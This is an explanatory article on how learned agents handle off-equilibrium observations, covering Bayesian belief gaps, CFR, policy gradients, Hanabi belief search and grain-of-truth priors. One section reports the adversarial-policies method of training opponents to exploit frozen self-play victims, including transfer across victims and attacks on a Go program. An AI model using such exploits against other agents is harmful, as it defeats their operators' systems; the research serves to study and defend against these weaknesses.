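# How learned agents should respond to unexpected and off-equilibrium observations

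## Why Bayes' rule gives no answer after an unexpected move

In game theory, an observation is off-equilibrium, or off-path, if it has probability zero when every player follows the strategies under study. A player who makes such an observation still has to act, but cannot use Bayes' rule, the standard way of learning from evidence, because the rule divides by the probability of the evidence, which here is zero. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly to decide which of their models' predictions to trust.

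This problem arises in practice for learned agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated play instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training covers only some of the ways other parties behave, so a deployed agent can meet a move that nothing in its training gave it reason to expect, and it must still respond.

### Trees, strategies and reach probability

A game tree shows every way a game can unfold. At each position, the player whose turn it is chooses among the branches leading out of it, and each complete path ends in a payoff for every player. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, players can't see each other's hands, so an information set contains one position for every combination of cards the others might have. A chess player sees the whole history, so each information set contains a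 single position.

A strategy, usually called a policy in machine learning, specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set where the player could have to move, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Bonanno (2024), in *Game Theory*, considers a player who plans to end a game at his first move and asks what it means for him to "choose" an action for a later turn that will never come. The choice may describe what he would do if he got there contrary to plan, or what the other player expects him to do. The puzzle is milder for a trained program because its policy is a function that returns an output for any input it can take, so we can see what it would do by giving it that input.

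Once every player's strategy is fixed, each position has a reach probability, which is the probability that play arrives there. It equals the product of the probabilities of all the choices leading to that position, so it is zero if any of those choices has probability zero. The reach probability of an information set is the sum of the reach probabilities of its positions.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. Expected payoffs weight each outcome by its probability, so a player's plan for an information set with reach probability zero does not affect that player's expected payoff. The Nash condition therefore does not require the plan to be sensible.

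### The entry example

A game with two players and two moves is enough to show the problem. The opponent moves first and can stay out, which ends the game, or enter in one of two ways, L or R. The agent sees that the opponent has entered but not which way, and answers l or r. For example, the opponent could be a firm that may enter a market with either of two products, and the agent an incumbent that must set its response before it learns which product is coming.

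| Opponent's move | Agent's reply | Opponent's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | none | 2 | 2 |
| L | l | 3 | 1 |
| L | r | 0 | 0 |
| R | l | 1 | 0 |
| R | r | 1 | 2 |

The agent has one information set, which contains the position after L and the position after R. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to L after seeing entry. Then l earns it p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, and r earns it p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2(1 − p). So l is better when p > 2/3, r is better when p < 2/3, and the agent is indifferent when p = 2/3.

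The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the first, (L, l), the opponent plays L and the agent answers l. If the agent answers l, the opponent earns 3 from L, 2 from Out and 1 from R, so L is its best move. If the opponent plays L, the agent earns 1 from l and 0 from r, so l is its best reply. In the second equilibrium, (Out, r), the agent plans to answer r, and the opponent stays out because it would then earn 2 from Out, 1 from R and 0 from L. The agent earns 2 whatever it planned, because it never gets to move. Osborne's (2018) lecture slides for *ECO2030* include a nearly identical game with the same pair of equilibria, but with slightly different payoffs and a threshold of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

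The players prefer different equilibria. The opponent gets 3 in (L, l) and 2 in (Out, r), while the agent gets 1 and 2. The agent therefore gains one unit if the opponent expects it to reply r, and it never has to give that reply because the opponent stays out. The opponent need not be certain of the reply. If the agent replies l with probability q, the opponent earns 3q by playing L, so staying out remains best as long as q is no more than 2/3.

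### Zero divided by zero

For a position h inside an information set I, Bayes' rule reads

P(h given I) = P(h) / P(I),

where P(h) and P(I) are reach probabilities under the strategies that the player takes the others to be using. In the entry example, if the opponent plays L with probability a and R with probability b, the rule gives p = a / (a + b). Take a = 1/9 and b = 5/9, figures from one of Bonanno's worked examples, with Out taking the remaining 3/9. Entry then happens two times in three, p comes out at 1/6, and the agent should answer r.

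In the equilibrium (L, l), a is 1 and b is 0, so p = 1. In (Out, r), a and b are both 0, so the formula gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of the identity p × P(I) = P(h). When P(I) and P(h) are both 0, the identity becomes p × 0 = 0, which holds for every p from 0 to 1, so it doesn't justify choosing one half over any other value.

In some games, the agent can fall back on the odds it started with. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, studies a market where chance first makes the entrant weak or strong, with equal probability, and only the entrant learns which. Suppose both types enter in equilibrium, and the entrant then stays out. The probability that it is weak is again undefined, for the same reason. But the incumbent can keep its original fifty-fifty odds, a convention called passive conjectures. The earlier entry example has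 no such starting odds, because L and R are the opponent's moves, and the agent's only probabilities for them were the two zeros in the opponent's strategy.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A player's beliefs and plans at an information set matter even if play never reaches it, because the plan can be the reason play never gets there.

Osborne gives another version of the game. In the lettering used here, the payoffs after R change to (0,2) if the agent answers l and (1,1) if it answers r, and everything else stays the same. Now l is better for the agent after both L (1 against 0) and R (2 against 1). Yet (Out, r) is still a Nash equilibrium. The opponent stays out because the agent would answer r, even though r is worse for the agent than l under any belief. Economists call this a non-credible threat.

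The older remedy, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that is a game in its own right. A subgame must begin at a single position and may not split an information set. The only subgame here is therefore the whole game, so subgame perfection does not rule out the empty threat.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, fixed this by making beliefs part of the solution. Their proposed solution is an assessment, which consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set. A belief assigns a probability to each position in the set. The assessment must satisfy two conditions.

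Sequential rationality requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every information set, reached or not, given the player's beliefs there and the other players' strategies. The player's whole remaining plan must be optimal. In an example from Bonanno, a player who moves twice cannot gain by changing either choice alone, but her strategy is not sequentially rational because changing both would raise her payoff from 1 to 2.

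Weak consistency requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If P(I) > 0, the belief at I must give each position h the probability P(h) / P(I). If P(I) = 0, any belief at I satisfies the condition, because the condition only restricts beliefs when P(I) > 0.

Sequential rationality rules out Osborne's empty threat, because no belief makes r optimal there, but it rules out nothing in the entry example. In that example, r is optimal for any p up to 2/3, and weak consistency allows any p at an information set that play does not reach. So (Out, r) with, say, p = 1/2 satisfies both requirements, as does (L, l) with p = 1.

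### A belief that play never tests

The two equilibria pass for very different reasons. In (L, l), the agent believes that the opponent chose L because the opponent does choose L, and an agent that believed otherwise would soon discover its mistake. In (Out, r), the agent would answer r because p is low, the opponent stays out because the agent would answer r, and no evidence about p ever arrives because the opponent stays out. An agent that starts with p = 0 and one that starts with p = 0.6 would therefore still hold those beliefs after a million rounds of play.

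Milchtaich (2026) opens *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* with a game of the same shape and uses the point to criticize the whole approach. An equilibrium strategy has to be optimal, but a belief at an unreached information set doesn't have to meet any such test, so the theorist chooses it much as one chooses a strategy, without having to justify it. The theorist also can't defend it as a convention that the players have settled into, because they never use it. This objection seems right, and it matters more to someone building an agent than to someone describing a market, who can report that both equilibria are possible, because the builder has to specify l, r or a mixture of the two.

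A belief that Rasmusen rejects gives a standard for judging the one behind (Out, r). In his market, the incumbent earns 50 by accommodating an entrant, 60 by fighting a weak one and 0 by fighting a strong one. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because they expect a fight, but this requires the incumbent to believe that an entrant is very probably weak. Rasmusen sets the probability of a strong entrant at 0.1, so fighting earns 54 on average. At the original probability of one half, fighting would earn only 30, and the incumbent would accommodate instead. He calls the equilibrium implausible because nothing explains why weak firms would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

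The entry example requires much less, since any p up to 2/3 will do. Two arguments, neither of which comes from Bayes' rule, support different values of p. Ignorance is often used to justify a belief of one half, which is well within the range. Forward induction (reading an unexpected move as the deliberate choice of a rational player) supports p = 1, because R never gives the opponent more than 1 while Out guarantees 2.

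Weak consistency permits beliefs that seem mistaken. Osborne describes a game in which chance picks one of two states with equal probability and player 1 either ends the game for a payoff of 1 or passes the move to player 2. Player 1 cannot see the state, so passing reveals nothing about it. But if player 1 never passes, weak consistency allows player 2 to believe that, after a pass, the first state would be three times as likely as the second. Given that belief, player 2 would choose a reply that gives player 1 nothing, so player 1 ends the game. If player 2 correctly believed the states were equally likely, player 2 would choose the other reply, and player 1 would get 2 by passing. Kreps and Wilson's full consistency condition rules out the mistaken belief by requiring beliefs to be limits of Bayesian beliefs under strategies that use every action. However, p in the entry example can still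 be anything from 0 to 1 under this condition.

### Three kinds of surprise

So far, "unexpected" has meant "having probability zero". Real agents face at least two other kinds of surprise, and Bayes' rule fails differently in each.

**A move can have probability zero under the assumed policies.** In the example above, the agent assumes the opponent plays Out with probability one, and the opponent enters. The agent's model includes the move and the information set it leads to, and the rules of the game fix the payoffs, so only the agent's belief at that information set is missing. The agent also learns that the opponent is not following the policy the agent had assumed.

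That last inference holds when there are finitely or countably many possible outcomes, but it can fail otherwise. Milchtaich discusses a game, due to Roger Myerson and Philip Reny, in which player 2 sees a number between 0 and 1 that either player 1 or a uniform random draw has selected. Every particular number has probability zero under the draw, yet the draw must produce one, so the number's appearance is no evidence that anyone deviated.

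**A move of very small probability.** Suppose that the agent's model of the opponent gives L a probability of one in a million and R three in a million. Bayes' rule then gives p = 1/4, and the agent answers r. Swapping the two probabilities, which changes each by only two in a million, would make p = 3/4, and the agent would answer l. In general, l is the better reply whenever L is more than twice as likely as R, so the decision depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. Hardly any model of behaviour is accurate to two parts in a million. In practice this can be worse than 0 / 0, because an undefined result is easy to detect, while here the agent gets a definite answer with no sign that it is based on noise.

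**An event that the agent's model cannot represent.** Suppose the opponent enters in a third way, which has its own payoffs, but the agent's tree contains only L and R. The agent sees entry and divides its belief between L and R. Neither is what happened, so no value of p is correct. Bayes' rule may well still give an answer, even a confident one, because it only compares the explanations in the tree with each other. The same happens if the opponent's payoffs differ from those the agent assumed, or if the observation matches no position in the tree.

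The agent can have trouble telling these cases apart. Entry by the unknown route looks the same to it as entry by L or R, and whether a probability is zero or very small often depends on how an engineer stored it.

### What counts as a learned agent

The term covers systems with rather little in common beyond having been trained. Three types matter most here.

A game-playing network is a neural network that takes in what a player can see and outputs a probability for each legal move. Designers commonly train it by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, which in effect builds in the assumption that its opponents use its own policy. The standard final step in such a network gives every legal move a probability above zero, so most moves that would otherwise have probability zero get a very small probability instead. Because the rules are fixed, events that the model cannot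 represent are rare.

A pricing algorithm sets a seller's prices in response to recent market conditions, including rivals' prices. A rival's sudden price cut corresponds to entry in the earlier example. The algorithm observes the new price but not the reason for it. The rival's costs may have fallen permanently, or it may be cutting prices for a week to win customers, and the best response can depend on which is true, as it does with L and R. Prices usually come from a finite grid, so it is clear whether the rival ever charged a given price in training. The model may not include the possibility of a new competitor or a change in what customers want.

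A language-model agent uses a large language model to write messages and operate software, for instance to negotiate a purchase on someone's behalf. It observes text, and the other party can write anything. Almost any particular email of a few hundred words, even a routine one, has a negligible probability. As with the random number between 0 and 1, the low probability of the exact words is therefore little evidence that something unusual has happened. The agent has to judge whether the message does something unusual, such as reopening a settled price, but it has no ready-made list of the things a message might do. Surprises from outside the agent's model of the situation should be most common for this type of agent.

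None of the three needs to contain a number that corresponds to p. A network trained on the entry example may contain no explicit representation of a belief about L and R, but it would still return a reply if shown an entry. It would behave like an expected-payoff maximiser with p at or below 2/3 if it replied r, and with p at or above 2/3 if it replied l. If training never included an entry, something other than evidence about entrants determined the reply.

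## What training leaves undetermined in situations it never reached

A program trained without any entries still returns l or r when an entry occurs. We can find out where that output comes from by following a learning algorithm through the entry example and checking how much each situation contributes to what the algorithm learns.

### Regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, underlies many strong poker programs. It plays a game against itself for many rounds and keeps a separate small learner at every information set. After each round, the learner at information set I computes a value for each action x:

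v(x) = the sum, over the positions h in I, of P₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, x).

Here u(h, x) is the player's expected payoff from choosing x at h if everyone then follows their current strategies. P₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to h. These values are called counterfactual because CFR leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach I.

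The regret for an action is its value minus the average value of the strategy the learner used in that round. The learner adds up each action's regrets over the rounds and, under the usual rule, called regret matching, plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) restates the result that makes this work. By switching to any other fixed strategy, a player could have gained, on average, at most the sum of the positive average regrets at the separate information sets. If all of those regrets shrink to zero, so does the player's overall regret.

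In the entry example, suppose the opponent plays L with probability a and R with probability b. At the agent's information set, l is worth a and r is worth 2b. These are the payoffs p and 2(1 − p) from before, multiplied by the probability of entry, a + b. This doesn't change which reply is better, but the difference between them shrinks as entry becomes rarer. If a and b are both zero, both replies are worth zero, neither adds any regret, and the learner keeps whatever strategy it had.

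A single round can fix that strategy permanently. Suppose both players start by choosing at random, so the opponent plays Out, L and R with probability 1/3 each. For the agent, l is worth 1/3, r is worth 2/3 and its current mixture is worth 1/2, so regret rises by 1/6 for r and falls by 1/6 for l. For the opponent, Out is worth 2, L 1.5 and R 1, against an average of 1.5, so only Out has positive regret. From the second round on, the opponent therefore always plays Out and the agent always plans r.

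So CFR arrives at (Out, r), and the agent's reply to entry depends entirely on one round against an opponent that had not yet learned anything. If the agent had begun by playing l nine times in ten, CFR would have arrived at (L, l).

### Policy gradients

Much of modern reinforcement learning uses policy gradients, which change the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. If the agent replies l with probability q, its expected payoff in the entry example is

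aq + 2b(1 − q) + 2(1 − a − b),

and the slope of this with respect to q is a − 2b. With no entry, the slope is zero. If L has probability one in a million and R three in a million, the slope is −0.000005, while in the equilibrium (L, l) it is 1. The push towards r exists, but it is 200,000 times weaker than the push towards l would be if the opponent always played L.

A program estimates the slope from sampled games, and a game that never visits an information set contributes nothing to the estimate there. An information set with reach probability one in a million comes up about 100 times in 100 million games. Those 100 visits can only roughly separate p = 0.6 from p = 0.7, although the agent should answer r in the first case and l in the second. Many of the visits may also come from early in training, when opponents still entered by mistake. If reaching a situation takes two independent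 one-in-a-million events, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 million games is about one in 10,000.

Policy gradients can also fail to improve a choice that CFR would improve. Morrill and colleagues show that policy gradients weight each information set by the player's own reach probability as well as the others'. In a one-player game called In or Out, the player chooses In or Out, and chooses again if the first choice was In. Choosing In twice gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. If x and y are the probabilities of In at the first and second choice, the expected reward is xy, so the slope is y for the first choice and x for the second. If the player starts at Out for both, both slopes are zero and the player never improves. CFR leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the second choice, so it still moves that choice toward In, and the first choice then improves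 too. Bonanno's player, who could gain only by changing both of her choices, is in the same position as the player who starts at Out for both.

The networks described earlier give every action a probability above zero, so x and y are never exactly zero. But if both are 0.001, both slopes are 0.001, so learning is slow.

### Optimal only where play can be observed

Morrill and colleagues give a name to the standard that CFR does meet: observable sequential rationality. They treat the record of many rounds of play as a source of recommended strategies and ask whether a player would have gained by departing from them. At every information set I, and for every departure under consideration, the average over the record of

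(the probability that the departing player plays towards I) × (the counterfactual value at I after departing − the counterfactual value at I without departing)

must be zero or less.

If the other players' strategies allow play to reach I, this condition matches sequential rationality with Bayesian beliefs, apart from a constant factor. It also applies at information sets that the player's own strategy avoids, so it requires the player to choose In at the second choice between In and Out. If the other players' strategies never allow play to reach I, every counterfactual value there is zero, so the condition holds whatever the player does.

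Full sequential rationality is stricter than observable sequential rationality and rules out Osborne's empty threat, a reply that no belief could justify. The weaker standard allows the threat because the opponent stays out, which makes both replies worth zero. CFR started from random play would learn l in that game, since the opponent sometimes enters in the first round, but the weaker standard does not require it.

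Morrill and colleagues regard the omission as harmless because a situation that nobody reached cannot matter in hindsight. This is a fair defence of a method for judging past play, but it doesn't help someone who deploys the resulting policy against new opponents, since those opponents may reach situations that the training opponents never did.

### False beliefs that learning preserves

Economists have studied a related problem in players who learn from experience. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about how the others play. Those beliefs are correct for situations that play reaches but can be false for the rest.

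Suppose that the agent in the entry example would reply l, but the opponent believes it would reply r. The opponent stays out, so it never learns that its belief is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent would earn 3 instead of 2 by playing L. In a Nash equilibrium where the opponent stays out, the agent's probability of replying l can be at most 2/3. Self-confirming equilibrium removes that limit, so the agent could have any plan.

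Players who experiment can correct some of these mistakes. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) studies large populations whose members meet at random, play a game, observe how it ended and update by Bayes' rule. Each newcomer's prior gives some weight to every way the others might play, so the update never involves dividing by zero. The paper examines which patterns of play persist when members live long and care about the future, which gives them a reason to try moves that may lower their payoff now.

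One of their games closely resembles the entry example. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 0, or enter by choosing In1 or In2. If player 1 enters, player 2 replies with L or R without seeing which of the two player 1 chose.

| Player 1's move | Payoffs if player 2 replies L | Payoffs if player 2 replies R |
|---|---|---|
| In1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| In2 | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

Player 2 can be wrong to assume that any entry is In2 and reply L, even though In1 is always worse for player 1 than staying out. A newcomer to the role of player 1 doesn't know how player 2 replies, and can find out by entering either way. In1 loses 1 for certain, while In2 risks a loss of 5. In1 has the smaller expected loss whenever the newcomer thinks the probability of L is below 4/7. If most experimenters use In1, player 2 is right to reply R, and the experimenters learn to stay out. Clark and colleagues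 prove that this outcome can persist.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the entry example. The opponent's move R always earns 1, while L earns 3q, so an opponent that enters to test the agent's reply will expect to earn more from R if it believes q is below 1/3. The few entries the agent sees would then mostly be R, and its reply r would be correct. The agent's beliefs about entrants should therefore depend on why they enter, which in this population is to learn.

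Players can also stop experimenting before they have explored the later parts of a game. In another game that Clark and colleagues discuss, three players move in turn, and each can pass or drop. Dropping ends the game and gives that player 1 and the others 0. If all three pass, each gets 2. Yet an outcome in which the first two players would drop and the third would pass can persist. The second player moves so rarely that experimenting isn't worthwhile, and so never learns that the third would pass. If the players instead chose complete strategies at the start and saw each other's strategies after every match, only the outcome in which everyone passes would survive. For trained agents, it therefore matters whether a training procedure records only the games they play or also what their policies would do elsewhere.

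### Generalization fills the gap

Basic CFR stores a separate strategy for every information set, so an unreached set keeps its old entry in the table. A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, so every update for a common situation also shifts its output in rare ones. Its output in a situation absent from training depends on what it learned from other situations.

Suppose one network sets replies in a hundred markets, and during training entrants appear in 99 of them, nearly all playing L. The network learns to reply l, and it will probably reply l in the last market too if the inputs look similar. This is a good guess if the markets also have similar payoffs and entrants, but training doesn't test whether they do.

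Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, faced this problem while building a partner for people in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They warn that a network's actions on input sequences unlike those in its training "can be arbitrarily bad". They also describe a problem with a common way to build such a partner, which is to train one network to imitate human players and then train a second to do as well as possible alongside the first. The imitator has no meaningful response to moves people never make, so the second network may learn to make a strange move because it happens to draw a useful response from the imitator. A person who sees that move is likely to be confused and may stop playing normally.

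### Exact and learned beliefs

Hanabi also allows a direct comparison between an agent that computes its beliefs and one that learns to predict them. Players see everyone's cards except their own and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. They learn about their own cards from hints and from what their partners do. Several Hanabi programs start with a blueprint, a policy trained before deployment that the agent can refine during play. To do so, the agent samples hands it might be holding at each turn, simulates the rest of the game for each possible action, and picks the action with the highest average score.

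A search method called SPARTA computes exact probabilities for the hands an agent might hold. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied it to a blueprint trained on human games. SPARTA assumes that the partner follows the blueprint. For each possible hand, it computes what the blueprint would do on seeing that hand, and it keeps only the hands that match what the partner did. If the blueprint would not have made the partner's move for any hand, SPARTA deletes every hand and the search has nothing to sample. This is equivalent to dividing zero by zero in Bayes' rule. Hu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that it can happen when partners depart even slightly from the blueprint.

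Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the filter with a neural network, mainly to make search faster. They generated games with the blueprint and trained the network to predict the player's hand from what the player had seen, one card at a time from oldest to newest. In standard two-player Hanabi, the blueprint averaged 24.08 points, exact search 24.52 and search with learned beliefs 24.48. A game took 47 seconds with learned beliefs and 215 with exact search.

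The network outputs probabilities for any history, including one that the blueprint could not have produced. Hu and colleagues (2022) call this ability critical for play with people, because real moves differ from the model's predictions. They report that learned beliefs often generalize well in such cases, but they don't measure how often, and the network's output does not show whether a given answer has any basis.

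Two results from the 2021 experiments show how learned beliefs go wrong. In the first, both players searched, so each moved a little differently from the blueprint that the other's belief network assumed. The extra search lowered the team's average from 24.48 to 24.34, with no error message or empty list to show why, though the team still did better than with the blueprint alone.

The other result concerns unfamiliar states. The program discards sampled hands that contradict the visible cards, and returns to the blueprint if too few remain. It did so in 0.1% of games when simulations ran to the end of the game, but in only 0.0083% when they stopped after a fixed number of steps. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations lead to states the blueprint had rarely explored. The evidence is thin, since each average score comes from 5,000 games and 0.1% of those is five. The check also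 catches only impossible hands, so the search goes ahead even if the network confidently predicts a hand that is possible but wrong.

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler safeguard in two board games where players cannot see each other's moves. The agent tracked ten sampled histories of the game, deleted those that conflicted with its observations, and followed its blueprint if none remained. In the main test, the blueprint picked legal moves at random, so every legal move had some chance of being played and the agent could run out of histories only because ten samples were too few. Running out therefore doesn't always mean that the opponent has done something unexpected.

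### Opponents that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly generalization can fail. Gleave and colleagues took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated robots in two-player contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. These policies had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each policy, which they called the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its weights, and was rewarded only for winning.

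In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The original blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the blocker caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues built a masked runner. It used the same policy, but its input always showed the blocker in a typical starting position.

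| Blocker | Share of wins against the normal runner | Share of wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original self-play blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | at most 1% |

The masked runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. For an ideal Bayesian agent, free information never lowers the expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it. The unmasked runner would have done well to keep running, but the unfamiliar observation made it do something else.

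Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the losses. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still were also unlike anything in training, yet they won less than 1% of games. Such opponents won 30% to 50% of games in the penalty shootout, but most victims coped with strange behaviour that nobody had optimized against them. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during normal games. Under this model, adversarial opponents produced the least likely activity, but random ones came close, so a detector for unusual activity would have trouble telling a dangerous opponent from a harmless one.

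The attacks worked less well when the victim observed less of the opponent. The adversary won much more often in sumo between humanoid robots, where 24 numbers described the opponent's position, than in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 did. Results varied even among the humanoids. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle an adversary that just knelt, but the adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents.

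These contests are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, so the runner's collapse proves that self-play had not reached equilibrium. Self-play would have corrected the runner only if its training opponents had learned to lie down, and nothing in training pushed them to learn that while ordinary blocking worked.

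Further training helped only partly. After the runner trained against the adversary, that adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. But they had to use a different method, lying in the runner's way and tripping it, which suggests the retraining had removed some of the confusion.

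Later work has extended both the defence and the attack. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* reports that agents became more resistant after retraining against its adversaries. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2022)* finds weaknesses in fairly simple settings and shows that an adversary trained against one victim can defeat others. An attacker may therefore not need access to the agent it wants to beat, and separately trained agents may share some gaps. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues have since trained adversarial policies that beat a Go program stronger than any human player.

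## Why a prior over opponents may not cover the ones an agent meets

An agent that expects every opponent to behave like its training partners cannot learn that a particular opponent behaves differently. The standard remedy in Bayesian game theory is to give the agent a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using before play starts. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the plan with the highest expected payoff under them. If the prior includes some opponents that enter, entry no longer has probability zero.

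Learning requires repetition, so suppose the agent in the entry example faces the same opponent in every round. After each entry, the agent can tell from its own payoff whether the opponent chose L or R, because each reply gives a different payoff after L than after R.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this procedure can work for all players at once, even though each is learning about others who are also learning. They studied games that repeat forever, in which players know their own payoffs, see all past actions and care less about later rounds.

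Their theorem requires beliefs to satisfy absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive probability under the strategies actually in use also has positive probability under each player's belief. An event can concern the whole infinite future, such as "the opponent never enters". A prior meets this condition if it contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

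If each player's belief meets the condition and each plays a best reply to that belief, the players' forecasts of future play approach the true probabilities. From some round on, play also closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone.

All this concerns only the play that occurs. Nachbar (1996) notes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that players who forecast actual play correctly can still be wrong about what would happen in situations that play never reaches. Kalai and Lehrer get around this by changing the strategies in those situations to match the players' beliefs.

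The theorem helps little with a first surprise, as a late entry shows. Suppose the agent's prior gives one chance in a million to an opponent that stays out for 999 rounds and then always plays L, three in a million to one that stays out equally long and then always plays R, and none to any other opponent that would first enter in round 1,000. The real opponent is the one that plays L. In round 1,000 the agent sees an entry, computes p = 1/4 and answers r, which earns it 0. The payoff reveals L, and the agent answers l from then on. The grain of truth limited the error to one round, but the agent based its reply in that round on two prior weights that the first 999 rounds had not tested.

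### A prior that never recovers

Without a grain of truth, the agent can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose it believes that the opponent enters in every round and is one of two types, each with probability 1/2. One type plays L nine times in ten and R otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The opponent actually alternates between L and R, starting with L.

| Round | Agent's probability for L | Agent's reply | Opponent's move | Agent's payoff |
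|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | r | L | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | l | R | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | r | L | 0 |
| 4 | 0.82 | l | R | 0 |

After each L, the agent becomes 90% sure that it faces the type that prefers L. After the R that follows, it returns to its initial belief, so it earns nothing in any round. It would average 1.5 per round if it knew the pattern, and 1 if it ignored all evidence and always answered r.

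This history would not trigger an alarm for impossible events, because the agent forecast each move with a probability of at least 0.18. But the prior gives n repetitions of the pair L, R a probability of 0.09 to the power n, which shrinks to zero, while the true probability is one, so absolute continuity fails. If the agent had considered only "always L" and "always R", the second round would have produced 0 / 0, which is easy to detect.

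The agent in the example can learn the alternating strategy if its prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. If that probability is one in a million, the agent is about 95% sure of the strategy after 14 rounds.

No prior lets an agent learn to predict every possible opponent, however widely it spreads its weight over strategies. Nachbar shows why. Every prior produces a rule for forecasting whether an opponent will go Left or Right. For any such rule, there is a possible opponent who goes Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of 1/2 or less, and Right otherwise. The rule's forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round, so an agent with that prior never learns to predict this opponent.

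These gaps matter because the missing opponents can include the players most worth predicting, who are themselves learning and choosing best replies. A useful prior therefore has to cover a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to that prior. Finding a reasonably large set of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, one small set of strategies contains a best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent uses. These strategies cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), points out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies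 the opponent's last move, is enough to put the best reply outside the set.

### Why caution is not enough

Nachbar's main theorem (1997) explains why larger sets run into the same trouble. He starts with a set of "conventional" strategies and requires that players learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and that each player have a best reply that is also conventional.

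He also requires the set to be neutral, which roughly means that nobody built the equilibrium into it. The set must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions alike, and must not shrink when a player gains more actions. If it contains a strategy, it must also contain trivial variants, such as one that swaps two actions. If it contains a strategy that randomizes, it must also contain a deterministic one that always picks an action the random one might have picked. The strategies a finite computer program can carry out form a neutral set, and so do those that remember only the last few rounds.

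The theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. If the players in such a game are impatient enough, no beliefs can meet both demands for a neutral set. In some games, such as matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they don't.

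The proof is easiest to follow in that game. Suppose a deterministic conventional strategy s is a best reply to player 1's belief. By neutrality, player 2's conventional strategies include one that does the opposite of s in every round. Against it, s loses every time, although player 1 could break even on average by tossing a coin. If player 1 could learn to predict this opponent, a best reply would use those predictions to stop losing. So s can be a best reply only if player 1 is so sure this opponent won't appear that it never learns to predict it, which violates the prediction requirement. Randomizing doesn't help, because every deterministic strategy that an optimal random strategy might follow must also be optimal.

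Nachbar gives an example with three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. If a player thinks the opponent might be using any of the three, none of them is a best reply, because none uses what the player learns. One best reply for player 1 is to show in every later round whatever player 2 showed in the first. Similarly, one best reply for player 2 is to show the opposite of player 1's first coin in every later round.

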